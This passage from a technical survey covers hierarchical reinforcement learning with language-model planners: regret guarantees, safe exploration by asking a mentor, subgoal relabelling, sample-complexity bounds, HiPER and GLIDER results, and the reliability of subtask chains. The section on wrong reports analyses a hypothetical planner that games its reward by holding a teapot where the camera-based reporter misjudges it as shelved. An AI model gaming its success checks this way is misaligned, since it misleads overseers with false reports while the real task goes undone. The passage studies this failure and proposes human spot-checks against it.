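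**Every token has positive probability.** The result for the language model's training error requires every next token to have probability at least a fixed $c_0 > 0$ for every $z$. The justification is that language usually offers several ways to say the same thing. But this conflicts with the premise that the labels come from experts who choose the best subgoal. In the kitchen example, the expert for kitchen 1 never chooses the counter.

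One could assume instead that experts make mistakes, say 1% of the time. This satisfies the premise if the mistakes are spread over all the alternatives. But a planner that imitates such experts perfectly will copy their mistakes, and with $H = 5$ this can lose up to 0.25 per episode indefinitely. Assuming that experts word each good subgoal in several ways wouldn't satisfy the premise, because it also requires bad subgoals to have positive probability.

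The same result relies on a *mixing time*, the time it takes for a random process's starting point to stop mattering. Here the process is the prompt, which keeps all earlier text. Two prompts that begin differently therefore never become alike, and the mixing time is infinite under the paper's definition. A limited context window that drops old text could fix this, but the Planner would lose part of the history on which its belief depends.

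### Premises about the Actor and the cost of mistakes

The regret theorems assume a fixed Actor, and regret measures how far the Planner falls short of the best planner for that Actor. If the Actor drops nine pots out of ten regardless of the instruction, a Planner can have zero regret and still fail 90% of the time.

The Actor must also stay the same throughout. Suppose a gripper is sound for its first 50 grasps and then wears out. A planner that treats $z$ as fixed needs about 39 more grasps before it assigns a probability of one half to wear, because the earlier grasps are evidence for a sound gripper. After 500 sound grasps, it needs about 370. Giving less weight to old episodes would shorten this delay, but the prompt would no longer produce the belief used in the proof.

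Including wear in the state instead of in $z$ doesn't help within this model. Each episode's starting state is drawn anew from the same distribution, so nothing in the state carries over from one episode to the next.

The theorems also assume **no irreversible harm**. Because each episode starts fresh, a teapot broken in one episode is whole again in the next, and breaking it can lose at most $H$, like any other failed episode. In a real kitchen, the damage lasts. If one in 1,000 exploratory episodes destroys something irreplaceable, the 2,146 exploratory episodes in the earlier example have an 88% chance of doing so at least once.

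This problem is not specific to language models. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume that all mistakes are recoverable and essentially try every behaviour. They instead let the payoff $\mu_t$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$, and maximize the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t,$$

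which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Under this measure, sublinear regret is not enough. If the expected number of disasters grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average per episode tends to zero, yet 10,000 episodes contain about 100 of them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore aims for *subconstant* regret, where the total itself tends to zero as the horizon grows.

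The agent achieves this by asking a mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the agent could learn the mentor's type of policy in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, both its regret and its rate of asking can tend to zero. In the later paper, the agent acts normally in situations close to those it has already asked about and asks in unfamiliar ones. The robot would ask a person about the high shelf instead of trying it at random. The guarantee depends on a mentor who is available and knows the answer. Other methods limit which plans or actions an agent can try during operation.

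### Low regret when the reports are wrong

Because reports, not states, determine the Planner's reward, errors in the reports can also distort the regret. In the theorem for imperfect training, He and colleagues use the trained Reporter to define it:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_z(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\bigl[ \hat{J}_z(\hat{\pi}^*_z, \omega^t) - \hat{J}_z(\hat{\pi}^t, \omega^t) \bigr].$$

$\hat{J}_z$ is the expected reward when the trained Reporter writes the reports, and $\hat{\pi}^*_z$ is the policy that maximizes it. Both the agent's score and the optimal score it is compared with therefore depend on what the Reporter writes.

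Suppose the task is to put a teapot on the shelf, and the Planner earns a reward of 1 if the final report is "the teapot is on the shelf". The Planner can tell the Actor to place the pot on the shelf, which works 90% of the time. Assume the Reporter's reports are correct when the Actor tries this. The Planner can also tell the Actor to hold the pot in front of the shelf. From the camera's position, the pot then looks as if it were on the shelf, and 98% of the time the Reporter reports that it is.

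| Subgoal | Pot really on the shelf | Reported on the shelf | Regret over 10,000 episodes | Real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place the pot on the shelf | 90% | 90% | 800 | 9,000 |
| Hold the pot in front of the shelf | 0% | 98% | 0 | 0 |

The agent that never does the job has zero regret, which is lower than the regret of 800 for the agent that does it 9,000 times. Further experience won't correct this, because the Planner's history contains only reports that match its predictions.

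The Reporter's training error, $\Delta_{\mathrm{Rep}}$, may not account for the problem, because it measures the difference between the trained Reporter and an ideal one that describes scenes exactly as the training data do. If the people who wrote those descriptions looked at the same camera images, they may have made the same mistake. If they did, the trained Reporter matches the ideal one, $\Delta_{\mathrm{Rep}}$ is zero, and holding the pot counts as optimal even under the theorem for perfect training.

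If the training descriptions were correct and only the trained Reporter is wrong, the error does appear in the bound. The Reporter is almost always wrong about a pot held in front of the shelf, so $\Delta_{\mathrm{Rep}}/\lambda_R$ must be at least 0.98 and the bound guarantees nothing, although the measured regret of holding the pot is still zero.

The agent's choice of subgoal depends on how it uses the language model. A human expert who wants the teapot on the shelf would recommend placing it there, and a planner that imitates the expert would do the same. The expert's intention thus keeps the agent from following the Reporter's mistake, although under the regret formula this is a loss of 0.08 per episode. A planner that uses the language model to simulate reports is not protected in this way, because it searches for the subgoal with the best predicted report. If the predictions are accurate,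 it will find that holding the pot scores highest.

To draw a conclusion about the real kitchen, one needs the rate of false success reports:

$$P(\text{on the shelf}) \ge P(\text{reported on the shelf}) - P(\text{reported on the shelf but not there}).$$

The last probability has to be measured in the situations that the agent brings about. If one test image in 1,000 shows a pot held in front of the shelf, and the Reporter is right about all the others, its accuracy on the test is about 99.9%. But if the agent chooses to hold the pot there, such images become the norm, and the Reporter is wrong 98% of the time.

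A person could estimate the rate by checking the shelf after randomly chosen episodes. If the agent always holds the pot, a single check will almost certainly reveal it. Rarer errors take more checks. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a person would need about 300 checks without a false report. The estimate applies only to the policy the agent was following at the time, so a Planner that is still learning needs new checks when its choices change.

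## Learning both levels and the data it takes

The regret theorems of He and colleagues assume that the actor has stopped learning. But many systems train the planner and the actor together, so the high-level transition model changes while the planner is still learning it.

### Why old planner data mislead

Suppose a robot's grasps succeed 20% of the time at first and 90% after long practice. The planner has records of 1,000 early grasps and 200 recent ones. If it averages them all, it estimates a success rate of 32%. If asking a person for help is worth as much as a grasp that works half the time, the planner asks for help, although ordering a grasp is now much better. Another 550 grasps at the new rate would bring the average up to 50%, but the planner won't collect them because it has stopped ordering grasps.

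The planner's old records are accurate, but they describe the actor as it was before further training. The planner's problem is therefore *non-stationary*, which means that its transition probabilities change over time. The actor's own records stay useful for longer, because a motor command has the same effect on the kitchen however skilled the actor has become. The actor's difficulty is that it practises only the subgoals the planner sets.

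The designer could discard the planner's old data whenever the actor changes, but each record takes many robot steps to collect. The designer could instead train the actor first and then freeze it. This makes the planner's problem stationary, but the actor can't learn anything new when the robot reaches an unfamiliar part of the task.

### Relabelling old subgoals

HIRO, an early method, keeps the old data but changes the labels. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk through a maze and push blocks. At fixed intervals, the planner chooses a subgoal $g_t$, a desired change in the positions of the robot's body and joints. The actor's reward is minus its remaining distance from the target:

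$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert.$$

Between the planner's choices, HIRO adjusts $g_t$ after every step so that the target stays in the same place.

Suppose the planner once asked for a move of five metres east, and the clumsy actor managed one metre. The current actor would manage all five. HIRO therefore replaces the subgoal in the old record with one for which the *current* actor would probably have taken the recorded actions $a_i$:

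$$\tilde{g} = \arg\max_{g} \; -\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \lVert a_i - \mu(s_i, g_i) \rVert^2.$$

Here $g_i$ is the candidate $g$ after the adjustments up to step $i$. HIRO tries only ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change that took place, and eight random variations on that change. In this example it would probably choose something close to "one metre east". No label is right if the current actor wouldn't take the recorded actions for any subgoal.

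Hindsight relabelling, which Andrychowicz and colleagues used to train actors, would relabel the subgoal as the change that took place. This differs from HIRO's relabelling when the actor makes consistent errors. If the current actor always stops 20% short, the hindsight label for a one-metre move is one metre, but the subgoal that now produces that move is 1.25 metres. In a later test on a U-shaped maze, *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) found that both kinds of relabelling sped up learning and that HIRO's worked better.

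With HIRO, the robot reached the end of its maze in 99% of trials. It succeeded in 92% when it had to push a block out of its way, and in 66% when it had to push a block into a chasm and walk across. A flat learner made almost no progress on any of these tasks. HIRO without relabelling did quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on the two with blocks. Nachum and colleagues also froze an actor after two million steps of practice. This hurt performance on the harder navigation tasks, which need different movements at different stages, but helped on a simpler task, gathering apples. They take the improvement as a sign that relabelling only partly corrects the old data.

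### A guarantee for learning both levels at once

Jonsson and colleagues avoid stale planner data by storing none. Their algorithm, HBPI-UCRL, works on problems with a finite number of states, where a designer has already split each state into a high-level part and a local part. In their example, the agent moves through a building of many rooms. The high-level state is the room, and the local state is the agent's position in the room and the location of any treasure there. The subgoals are to reach a particular exit or the final goal. All rooms share the same local dynamics, so a step in one room is evidence about every other room.

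The algorithm counts how often each action has led from one local state to another, and uses the counts to estimate the transition probabilities with margins of error. For each subgoal, it finds the policy that would be best if the true probabilities were the most favourable ones within those margins. This optimism makes the agent try actions it knows little about. The algorithm then builds a high-level model by calculating where each policy would take the agent after a fixed number of steps. It plans over subgoals with similar optimism, runs an episode, and updates the counts. It repeats this process until its bound on the planner's error is small enough.

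When the actor's policy changes, HBPI-UCRL simply recalculates the high-level model, since the local counts are still valid. But a good actor by the local measure must also be a predictable one for the planner. Let $V_g^{\mu}(s)$ be the actor's expected local reward for subgoal $g$, $P^{\mu}$ its distribution of end states, and $R^{\mu}$ the task reward it collects on the way. For any policy $\mu$ and any optimal policy $\mu^*$ for the subgoal, Jonsson and colleagues assume that

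$$\lVert P^{\mu}(\cdot \mid s,g) - P^{\mu^*}(\cdot \mid s,g) \rVert_1 \le 2\,\bigl|V_g^{\mu}(s) - V_g^{\mu^*}(s)\bigr|,$$

$$\bigl|R^{\mu}(s,g) - R^{\mu^*}(s,g)\bigr| \le \bigl|V_g^{\mu}(s) - V_g^{\mu^*}(s)\bigr|.$$

An actor that is nearly optimal for its local reward must end up in nearly the same states, and receive nearly the same task reward, as an optimal one. Any progress on the subtasks then makes the high-level model more accurate.

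These conditions are easy to violate. Suppose the local reward for "put the pot on a shelf" is 1 for the upper shelf and 0.99 for the lower one. An actor that always uses the lower shelf earns only 0.01 less than an optimal actor, so the first condition allows a difference of 0.02 between their end states. The actual difference is 2, the largest possible, and a planner that expects the pot on the upper shelf is wrong every time.

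Ordinary failures can violate the first condition too. Suppose the highest achievable success rate for grasping the pot is 90%, and two actors both reach it. After a failure, one leaves its gripper above the stove and the other moves it back to the counter. Their local values are equal, so the condition allows no difference in end states, but the difference is 0.2. A reset that moved the gripper to the same place after every failure would remove this violation. In all the examples that Jonsson and colleagues know to satisfy their conditions, the optimal actor ends in a single state with certainty.

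The second condition fails if the local reward omits something that the task rewards. In the building, the local reward therefore includes treasures as well as exits. Otherwise, two actors could both be optimal for "leave by the left exit" while collecting different amounts of treasure.

### How much data the hierarchy saves

Let $M$ be the number of rooms, $S$ the number of local states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of subgoals per episode and $H_a$ the number of steps per subgoal. Under these conditions, Jonsson and colleagues bound the number of episodes HBPI-UCRL needs to find, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of its target. They compare this bound with that of BPI-UCRL, a flat algorithm of the same kind. The table omits constants and logarithms and applies for small $\delta$.

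| Rewards | Hierarchical learner | Flat learner |
|---|---|---|
| Any reward from 0 to 1 per step | $SA H^4 H_a^6 / \varepsilon^2$ | $M SA H^4 H_a^4 / \varepsilon^2$ |
| Sparse: at most 1 in total | $SA H^2 H_a^2 / \varepsilon^2$ | $M SA H^2 H_a^2 / \varepsilon^2$ |

In the general case, the hierarchical bound is lower only if $M$ exceeds $H_a^2$. With ten steps per subgoal, the building must have more than 100 rooms. With sparse rewards, the hierarchical bound is lower by a factor of $M$, so it is 100 times lower for 100 rooms.

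Both columns are upper bounds, so their ratio compares the two algorithms' guarantees, not how much data they need. The targets also differ, because the flat learner aims for flat optimality and the hierarchical one only for recursive optimality. More importantly, the factor of $M$ comes from knowing that the rooms are alike, and a flat learner that knew this could pool its data in the same way. Jonsson and colleagues mention a 2020 result by Wen and colleagues that replaces the size of the whole state space with that of a subproblem, using an algorithm that doesn't learn a hierarchical policy.

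The experiments used deterministic rooms of three by three cells without treasures, in buildings of 4 to 324 rooms. The flat learner became too slow to run at 121 rooms. The hierarchical learner's stopping time grew with the square root of the number of rooms. Since the number of subgoals per episode also grew at this rate, the stopping time was proportional to $H$, whereas the bound grows with $H^2$. The true requirement may therefore be lower than the bound. In small buildings the hierarchical learner reached a good policy sooner than the flat one but stopped later, because it needed extra episodes to certify that the policy was good.

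The closest earlier guarantee is in *Efficient Exploitation of Hierarchical Structure in Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, by Drappo, Robert and colleagues. Their algorithm allows rooms of different shapes but assumes that every subgoal has one end state, which the optimal actor always reaches. According to Jonsson and colleagues, a standard conversion of that algorithm's regret bound gives a number of episodes proportional to $1/\delta^2$, while their own bound depends on $\log(1/\delta)$. For a 1% chance of failure ($\delta = 0.01$), these factors are 10,000 and about 4.6.

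Another way to get a guarantee is to simplify the planner's problem. Li, Salvat Niell and colleagues (2024), in *Dyadic Reinforcement Learning*, designed an algorithm for a trial that helps young patients take their medication. The upper level decides each week whether to suggest a game for patient and parent, and the lower level decides each day whether to send the patient a message. The upper level ignores the effect of its choice on later weeks. For $K$ families and $W$ weeks, regret is of order $\sqrt{KW}$, the usual rate for a flat learner. The algorithm converges to the best policy if the weekly choices have no later effects, and it still worked well in simulations where they did.

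### A lower bound that seems to disagree

Robert, Pike-Burke and Faisal (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, derived a lower bound on the data that a class of hierarchical algorithms needs. As Jonsson and colleagues report it, with $K$ now the number of subgoals to choose from, the bound is of order

$$\max\left( \frac{SAK H_a^2}{\varepsilon^2}, \; \frac{M K H^2}{\varepsilon^2} \right).$$

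Unlike the upper bounds for HBPI-UCRL, the second term of the lower bound grows with the number of rooms, so in a large enough building the algorithm would need fewer episodes than the supposed minimum. Jonsson and colleagues acknowledge that the results are inconsistent as stated and offer an explanation for each term.

The first term contains $K$ because Robert and colleagues allow each subgoal to have its own dynamics, so the learner has to study each one separately. HBPI-UCRL assumes that subgoals share dynamics, and the lower bound doesn't apply to this easier subset of problems.

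For the second term, Jonsson and colleagues believe that the lower bound covers only algorithms that must learn the high-level model by sampling high-level transitions, whereas HBPI-UCRL calculates that model from local data. The 2023 abstract limits the bound to a "considered class" of goal-conditioned algorithms. An earlier workshop version, *Sample Complexity of Hierarchical Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*, used the bound to design a form of Q-learning, which learns from sampled transitions. Both facts fit the explanation, but Jonsson and colleagues don't prove it. Their experiments can't settle it, because a lower bound concerns the hardest problems in a class, and the experiments use identical deterministic rooms, which are easy.

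If the explanation is right, both theorems can be true, and the number of high-level states matters only for a planner that has to learn from its own experience. HIRO's planner learns this way, as do most planners that use neural networks. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which appeared after the paper by Jonsson and colleagues, still uses the 2023 expression to estimate the benefit of its hierarchy.

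### An exponential gap, given the right hierarchy

In *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Chua, Lei and Lee (2021) prove a much larger gap for an agent that first practises on related tasks. They divide the states into clusters, such as rooms, with entrances and exits. Movement inside a cluster works the same way in every task, but the exits can change. For example, a gate may be open in one task and closed in another.

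The gap appears in a cluster shaped like a binary tree. The agent walks from the root to one of the leaves. From most leaves it has a one-half chance of reaching a state with exits, and from one special leaf the chance is slightly higher. Only one exit pays a reward. The special leaf is the same in every related task, but the paying exit varies. An agent that knows the hierarchy only has to find the paying exit, while an agent that doesn't must also find the special leaf. Over $N$ episodes of $H$ steps each, where $H$ now counts primitive actions, their regrets are

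$$O\bigl(\sqrt{H^2 N}\bigr) \quad \text{and} \quad \Omega\bigl(2^{W/2}\sqrt{H^2 N}\bigr).$$

$W$ is the width of the cluster, a limit on the number of steps needed to get from one of its states to another. The theorem has $W$ in the exponent, although the paper's introduction has $H$. If $W$ is 20, the extra factor is 1,024. Average regret falls with the square root of the number of episodes, so the second agent needs about a million times as many episodes to reach the same average, ignoring constants.

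The comparison doesn't count the data required for the practice tasks. The first agent receives an exact *hierarchy oracle*, which returns the best policy for any task inside a single cluster. A flat agent told about the special leaf would have much the same advantage. The theorem therefore measures how valuable knowledge from earlier tasks can be when a new task has the same structure.

Chua and colleagues also show how an agent can approximately learn the hierarchy. Each exit must matter to the best policy in at least one practice task, and the exit's behaviour must differ measurably between tasks. An agent that has solved a task never walks up to a closed gate, so it may not notice that the gate can change. The algorithm therefore constructs a version of the task with the gate open, as it was in another task. If this version has a better solution, the agent tries that solution in the real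 task and discovers that the gate is closed.

The new task must also suit the hierarchy. Its rewards must lie inside one cluster or at exits, and the best policy should pass through only a few exits. Movement inside clusters should be nearly deterministic. If it isn't, the bound includes a fixed loss for every episode, because an agent that has committed to an exit can't switch to another when it is delayed on the way.

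### How much of the benefit is exploration

Neither theorem explains why HIRO did so well in a single maze, with no identical rooms or practice tasks. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) analyzed HIRO on four tasks with the same kind of simulated robot to find out why. Hierarchy might help the agent learn from its data or collect better data.

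To separate these effects, they trained a flat agent alongside HIRO. It got 70% of its training data from its own experience and 30% from HIRO's, and it learned from rewards summed over several steps, as a planner does. This agent did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. Without HIRO's data, a flat agent made almost no progress, even with the summed rewards. The hierarchy therefore helped mainly by leading the robot to useful places.

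They then built two flat agents that explore somewhat like a hierarchical one. The first alternates between a policy that maximizes reward and a policy that walks to random targets, keeping each for several steps. The second switches at random among five policies that all maximize reward. Each agent matched HIRO on three of the four tasks and failed on a different one. Switching at every step usually worked much worse than keeping a policy for longer.

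Nachum and colleagues limit their conclusion to the tasks and designs they tested. They didn't test whether skills transfer to new tasks, and they gave the planner a convenient set of subgoals, positions relative to the robot. Chua and colleagues see their exponential gap as further support for the exploration account, since the flat agent does worse because it has to search the leaves of the tree. Later work on language-model agents has found gains that are harder to explain by exploration.

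### Separate credit for switching, planning and acting

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, trained a single language model to act as both planner and actor. On every turn the model writes three things in order: a decision to keep or switch its subgoal, the subgoal itself, and an action. If it decides to keep the subgoal, it copies the old one. With $q_t = 1$ for a switch and 0 otherwise, the probability of its output is

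$$\pi(q_t \mid s_t, g_{t-1}) \; \pi(g_t \mid s_t)^{q_t} \; \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g_t).$$

In a household task such as cleaning a cup and putting it in a cabinet, the reward comes only at the end. If the agent fails because it went to the wrong cabinet, a flat method may also penalize the earlier steps that found the cup. HiPER reduces this problem by computing a separate *advantage* for each kind of decision. An advantage is an estimate of how much better a decision turned out than expected, and training makes decisions with positive advantages more likely.

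The method learns two value functions. $V^{\text{high}}(s)$ is the expected return when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal, and $V^{\text{low}}(s,g)$ is the expected return while it pursues $g$. If the agent next chooses a subgoal at time $b$, the simplest version of the action's advantage is

$$\hat{A}^{\text{low}}_t = \sum_{i=t}^{b-1} \gamma^{i-t} r_i + \gamma^{b-t} V^{\text{high}}(s_b) - V^{\text{low}}(s_t, g).$$

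If the expected return is 0.5 while the agent looks for a cup and 0.7 once it has found one, then with little discounting the search has an advantage of about 0.2, regardless of what happens later at the cabinet. Later results do affect the advantage for the choice of subgoal, because HiPER treats everything until the next subgoal switch as one step.

The advantage of the keep-or-switch decision is

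$$\hat{A}^{\text{switch}}_t = (q_t - \beta_t)\bigl[V^{\text{high}}(s_t) - V^{\text{low}}(s_t, g_{t-1})\bigr],$$

where $\beta_t$ is the model's current probability of switching. The bracket makes the same comparison as the classical interruption rule, but here it trains the decision instead of making it. If a new subgoal is worth 0.7, the old one is worth 0.4 and the model switches 25% of the time, then switching has an advantage of 0.225 and keeping has one of −0.075.

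HiPER also avoids stale planner data because it learns only from episodes the current model has just produced, so it can't reuse old episodes as HIRO does. Peng and colleagues prove that, with exact value functions and no shortcuts in estimating returns, the three advantages give the correct gradient on average. Under similar assumptions, the action's advantage is no noisier than in a flat method, and less noisy if the subgoals and switches carry information about future reward that the state lacks.

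The HiPER experiments used ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three training runs. "Examine" means finding an object and looking at it under a lamp, and "two objects" means finding and placing two things in turn.

| Training method | ALFWorld, all tasks | Examine | Two objects | WebShop |
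|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 26.4% | 4.2% | 19.5% |
| PPO | 82.8% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 68.7% |
| RLOO | 75.5% | 78.2% | 48.9% | 65.7% |
| GRPO | 85.4% | 68.4% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 75.2% |
| HiPER | 97.4% | 84.8% | 95.5% | 83.3% |

PPO uses a learned value function, while RLOO and GRPO compare several attempts at the same task. GiGPO also compares actions that different attempts took in the same state. HiPER passed 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, while PPO and GRPO took about 140. Peng and colleagues emphasize the gains on tasks with several dependent parts. With this model, the gain over GiGPO was 16.3 percentage points on two-object tasks but only 2.1 on examining tasks. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the gains were 14.9 and 24.2 points, though the second varied a lot between runs.

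Part of the gain comes from the output format. Peng and colleagues retrained the smaller model with the other methods but had it write switches and subgoals, as HiPER does.

| Training method, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, usual format | ALFWorld, HiPER's format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | | 95.3% |

HiPER scores 27.1 points higher than ordinary PPO, with 13.1 points coming from the format and 14.0 from the separate advantages. It scores 8.6 points higher than GiGPO. The format accounts for about half of that gain, and the remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the spread between runs. On the two-object tasks, GiGPO with HiPER's format scored slightly higher than HiPER, 92.9% to 91.3%.

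The 14-point gain over PPO with the same format suggests that hierarchy can help an agent learn from its data as well as collect it. Exploration may still contribute to the gain, because an agent that learns faster also soon collects better data. Training on a fixed dataset gives a cleaner test. *Divide and Conquer* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced GLIDER, which first imitates recorded episodes and then learns from the rewards in them, without exploring in either stage. On unfamiliar science experiments in a text-based simulator, Llama-3-8B scored 68.3 with the hierarchy and 53.9 without it. The gap was about 5 points for models with one and three billion parameters. However, the hierarchical version also learned from subgoals and signals of their completion, so some of its advantage may come from this extra information.

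### One network for both levels

GLIDER also uses one language model for both levels, with a prompt that sets its role. The actor receives a reward of 1 for completing its subgoal, whether or not the subgoal was useful, so the two levels still have different objectives. In HiPER, every advantage depends on the reward for the whole task, so an actor given the subgoal of finding a cup gets full credit for doing something else that makes success more likely. This is the opposite of Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding, so HiPER's subgoals need not describe what the actor is doing.

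HiPER's levels don't differ in information either, because the model writes the action right after the subgoal and from the same prompt. They differ only in time scale, and even that difference depends on whether the actor uses the subgoal. If the actor ignored it, $V^{\text{low}}(s,g)$ would equal $V^{\text{high}}(s)$ for every $g$, and the switching advantage would always be zero. Early in training the model switched subgoals often, and later it kept each one for several turns. This shows that it learned to commit to its subgoals, but is weaker evidence that the subgoals guide its actions.

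When the planner and actor share weights, an update that improves the choice of subgoals can also change how the model carries them out, so a designer can't hold the actor fixed while the planner learns. When GLIDER adapts to a new task, it freezes the low-level skills and trains only the planner. Doing this with a shared model requires a separate frozen copy for the actor, and the two no longer share weights once the planner is updated.

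Nachum and colleagues found in 2019 that HIRO performed worse when one network with two outputs replaced its two separate networks. Those networks were small and trained from scratch. A language model has already learned a good deal about both planning and acting, so sharing one model between the two levels may do less harm. HiPER's ablation doesn't test this because it used a single model throughout.

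## Reliability of a chain of subtasks

Training can make an actor good at every subtask but still unreliable over a whole task, because each subtask is another chance to fail. If $n$ subtasks must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability $p$ regardless of what happened before, the chain succeeds with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.95$, a chain of five subtasks succeeds with probability 0.774. Raising that to 0.95 requires $p = 0.95^{1/5} \approx 0.990$, so the failure rate per subtask has to fall from 5% to about 1%. With $p = 0.99$, a chain of fifty subtasks succeeds with probability 0.605.

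Retries help a great deal. Let $r$ be the share of failures that the robot both detects and can recover from. If it may retry each subtask once, the success probability of a subtask becomes

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,r\,p.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $r = 0.8$, a subtask with one retry succeeds with probability 0.988, and a chain of five succeeds with probability about 0.94. Unlimited retries would raise the chain's probability only to 0.949, because one attempt in a hundred ends in a failure that the robot misses or cannot undo. If the robot could detect and recover from every failure, one retry per subtask would give 0.988 for the whole chain.

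These products can underestimate or overestimate the chance of success when failures share a cause. Suppose the 5% failure rate comes entirely from poor light, which makes every subtask fail on one day in twenty. The chain then succeeds 95% of the time instead of 77%, but retrying on a dark day doesn't help. *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) contains a milder case, in which the same language-model actor received plans from two different planners on 134 text-based household tasks. Fifty tasks failed under both planners, 25 under only one and 23 under only the other. If the failures had been independent, about 41 tasks would have failed under both. When one planner's plan failed, the other's succeeded only about a third of the time, compared with about 45% across all tasks.

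The product of the subtasks' success rates is too optimistic when one subtask ends in a bad starting state for the next. Suppose a robot carries a teapot successfully 95% of the time when it grips the handle and 60% when it grips the body. If every test of carrying starts with a grip on the handle, but three in ten successful grasps end around the body, the true success rate for carrying is 84.5%, not 95%. A temporary fault can have the same effect. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) describes an experiment in which a robot's joint was locked for a number of steps and then released. The longer the fault lasted, the less often the robot completed the task afterwards, although its joints were working normally again.

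### A lower bound for the whole task

Neary and colleagues avoid both problems by asking more of each subtask. In their framework, a *subsystem* is an option with a deadline:

$$c = (I_c, F_c, T_c, \pi_c).$$

The entry conditions $I_c$ are the states where it may start, the exit conditions $F_c$ are the states it should reach, $T_c$ is its time limit and $\pi_c$ is its policy. A designer supplies the first three, and the subsystem learns the policy. Its specification is a minimum success probability $p_c$ that must hold from every entry state:

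$$\Pr(\text{reach } F_c \text{ within } T_c \text{ steps} \mid s, \pi_c) \ge p_c \quad \text{for all } s \in I_c.$$

The subsystems must also be *composable*. For any two subsystems, either all or none of the exit states of one must be entry states of the other. The exit state a subsystem reaches therefore doesn't affect which subsystems can start next.

The planner works with a small high-level model. Each of its states groups together all the environment states in which the same subsystems can start, and there is one goal state and one failure state. Running subsystem $c$ leads to its successor state with probability $p_c$ and to the failure state otherwise. The values of $p_c$ are unknown at first. If every subsystem meets its specification, then for any high-level policy,

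$$\Pr(\text{task succeeds in the environment}) \;\ge\; \Pr(\text{model reaches the goal}).$$

The proof starts with one sequence of subsystems that leads to the goal. The first subsystem ends in one of several possible exit states. The next subsystem succeeds with probability at least $p_c$ from each of them, so this bound holds even though the probabilities of the exit states are unknown. Repeating the argument along the sequence shows that the real probability of completing it is at least the product in the model, and summing over all such sequences gives the theorem.

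The proof does not assume that failures are independent. Darkness is part of the state, so a subsystem that may start in a dark kitchen must achieve $p_c$ in the dark. The bound therefore holds even when failures are correlated, but it can be too low to be useful. In the example where every subtask fails in the dark, $p_c$ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing, although the chain works on 95% of days. The model treats every failure as final, so a retry counts only if it happens inside a subsystem, before the time limit.

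### Dividing the target and revising it

Someone who wants a 95% chance of success overall still has to decide what to demand of each subsystem. Neary and colleagues let an optimizer choose the route and the requirements together:

$$\min_{x,\,p} \; \sum_c p_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{(s,c)\,\to\,\text{goal}} x(s,c)\, p_c \ge 0.95.$$

Here $x(s,c)$ is the expected number of times the planner runs subsystem $c$ in high-level state $s$. Further constraints make the planner leave each state as often as it enters it, counting the start as one entry. For a single chain of five subsystems, the solution sets each subsystem's requirement to 0.990. A subsystem that the route doesn't use has a requirement of zero and needs no training. Since every subsystem on the route adds nearly 1 to the sum, the optimization favors routes with few subsystems.

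The algorithm alternates between this calculation and training. It trains a subsystem that falls short of its requirement, for instance the one with the largest gap, estimates its new success rate from trial runs, and solves the problem again. It never sets a subsystem's requirement below the success rate already achieved, and it fixes the requirement at that rate once the subsystem has used up its training budget. It stops when the predicted success of the whole task passes the target, or when no set of requirements can reach the target.

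The main test was a grid labyrinth with twelve subsystems, each for crossing one room. Touching lava ended the task, and each action had a 10% chance of having the effect of a different one. The shortest route needed four subsystems and led through lava. The optimizer required a success rate of 0.97 from two of them and almost 1 from the others. After its full budget of 500,000 training steps, the subsystem for the upper lava room reached only 0.88. The optimizer then switched to a longer route without lava and required 0.99 from each of its five subsystems, as in the arithmetic above. All five reached that rate, and the success rate for the whole task passed 0.95. Throughout training, the predicted success rate closely matched the measured one.

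In a second version, the agent saw only images of its immediate surroundings. The lava-room subsystem reached 0.94, so the model predicted 0.91 for the whole route. This was four percentage points below the requirement, and the algorithm again switched to the longer route.

In the first labyrinth, the method needed fewer than two million training steps, while a single policy for the whole task needed about thirty million. Neary and colleagues call this comparison unfair because only their method received the entry and exit conditions. The reuse of subsystems is a better argument for the framework. They arranged six rooms into four labyrinths, in which the agent had to roll a ball to the goal. The first labyrinth required training three subsystems, and the second required only one more. The fourth required none, and the algorithm predicted, before the agent had taken a step there, that the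 existing subsystems would meet the 0.95 target.

### How far to trust the numbers

The theorem requires a success probability that holds even from the worst entry state. The experiments estimated it with 300 runs from randomly chosen entry states, which measures an average. That average can be 0.99 even if the success rate is 0.5 from one entry state in fifty and 1 from the rest. If the previous subsystem always ends in that one state, the next subsystem succeeds only half the time.

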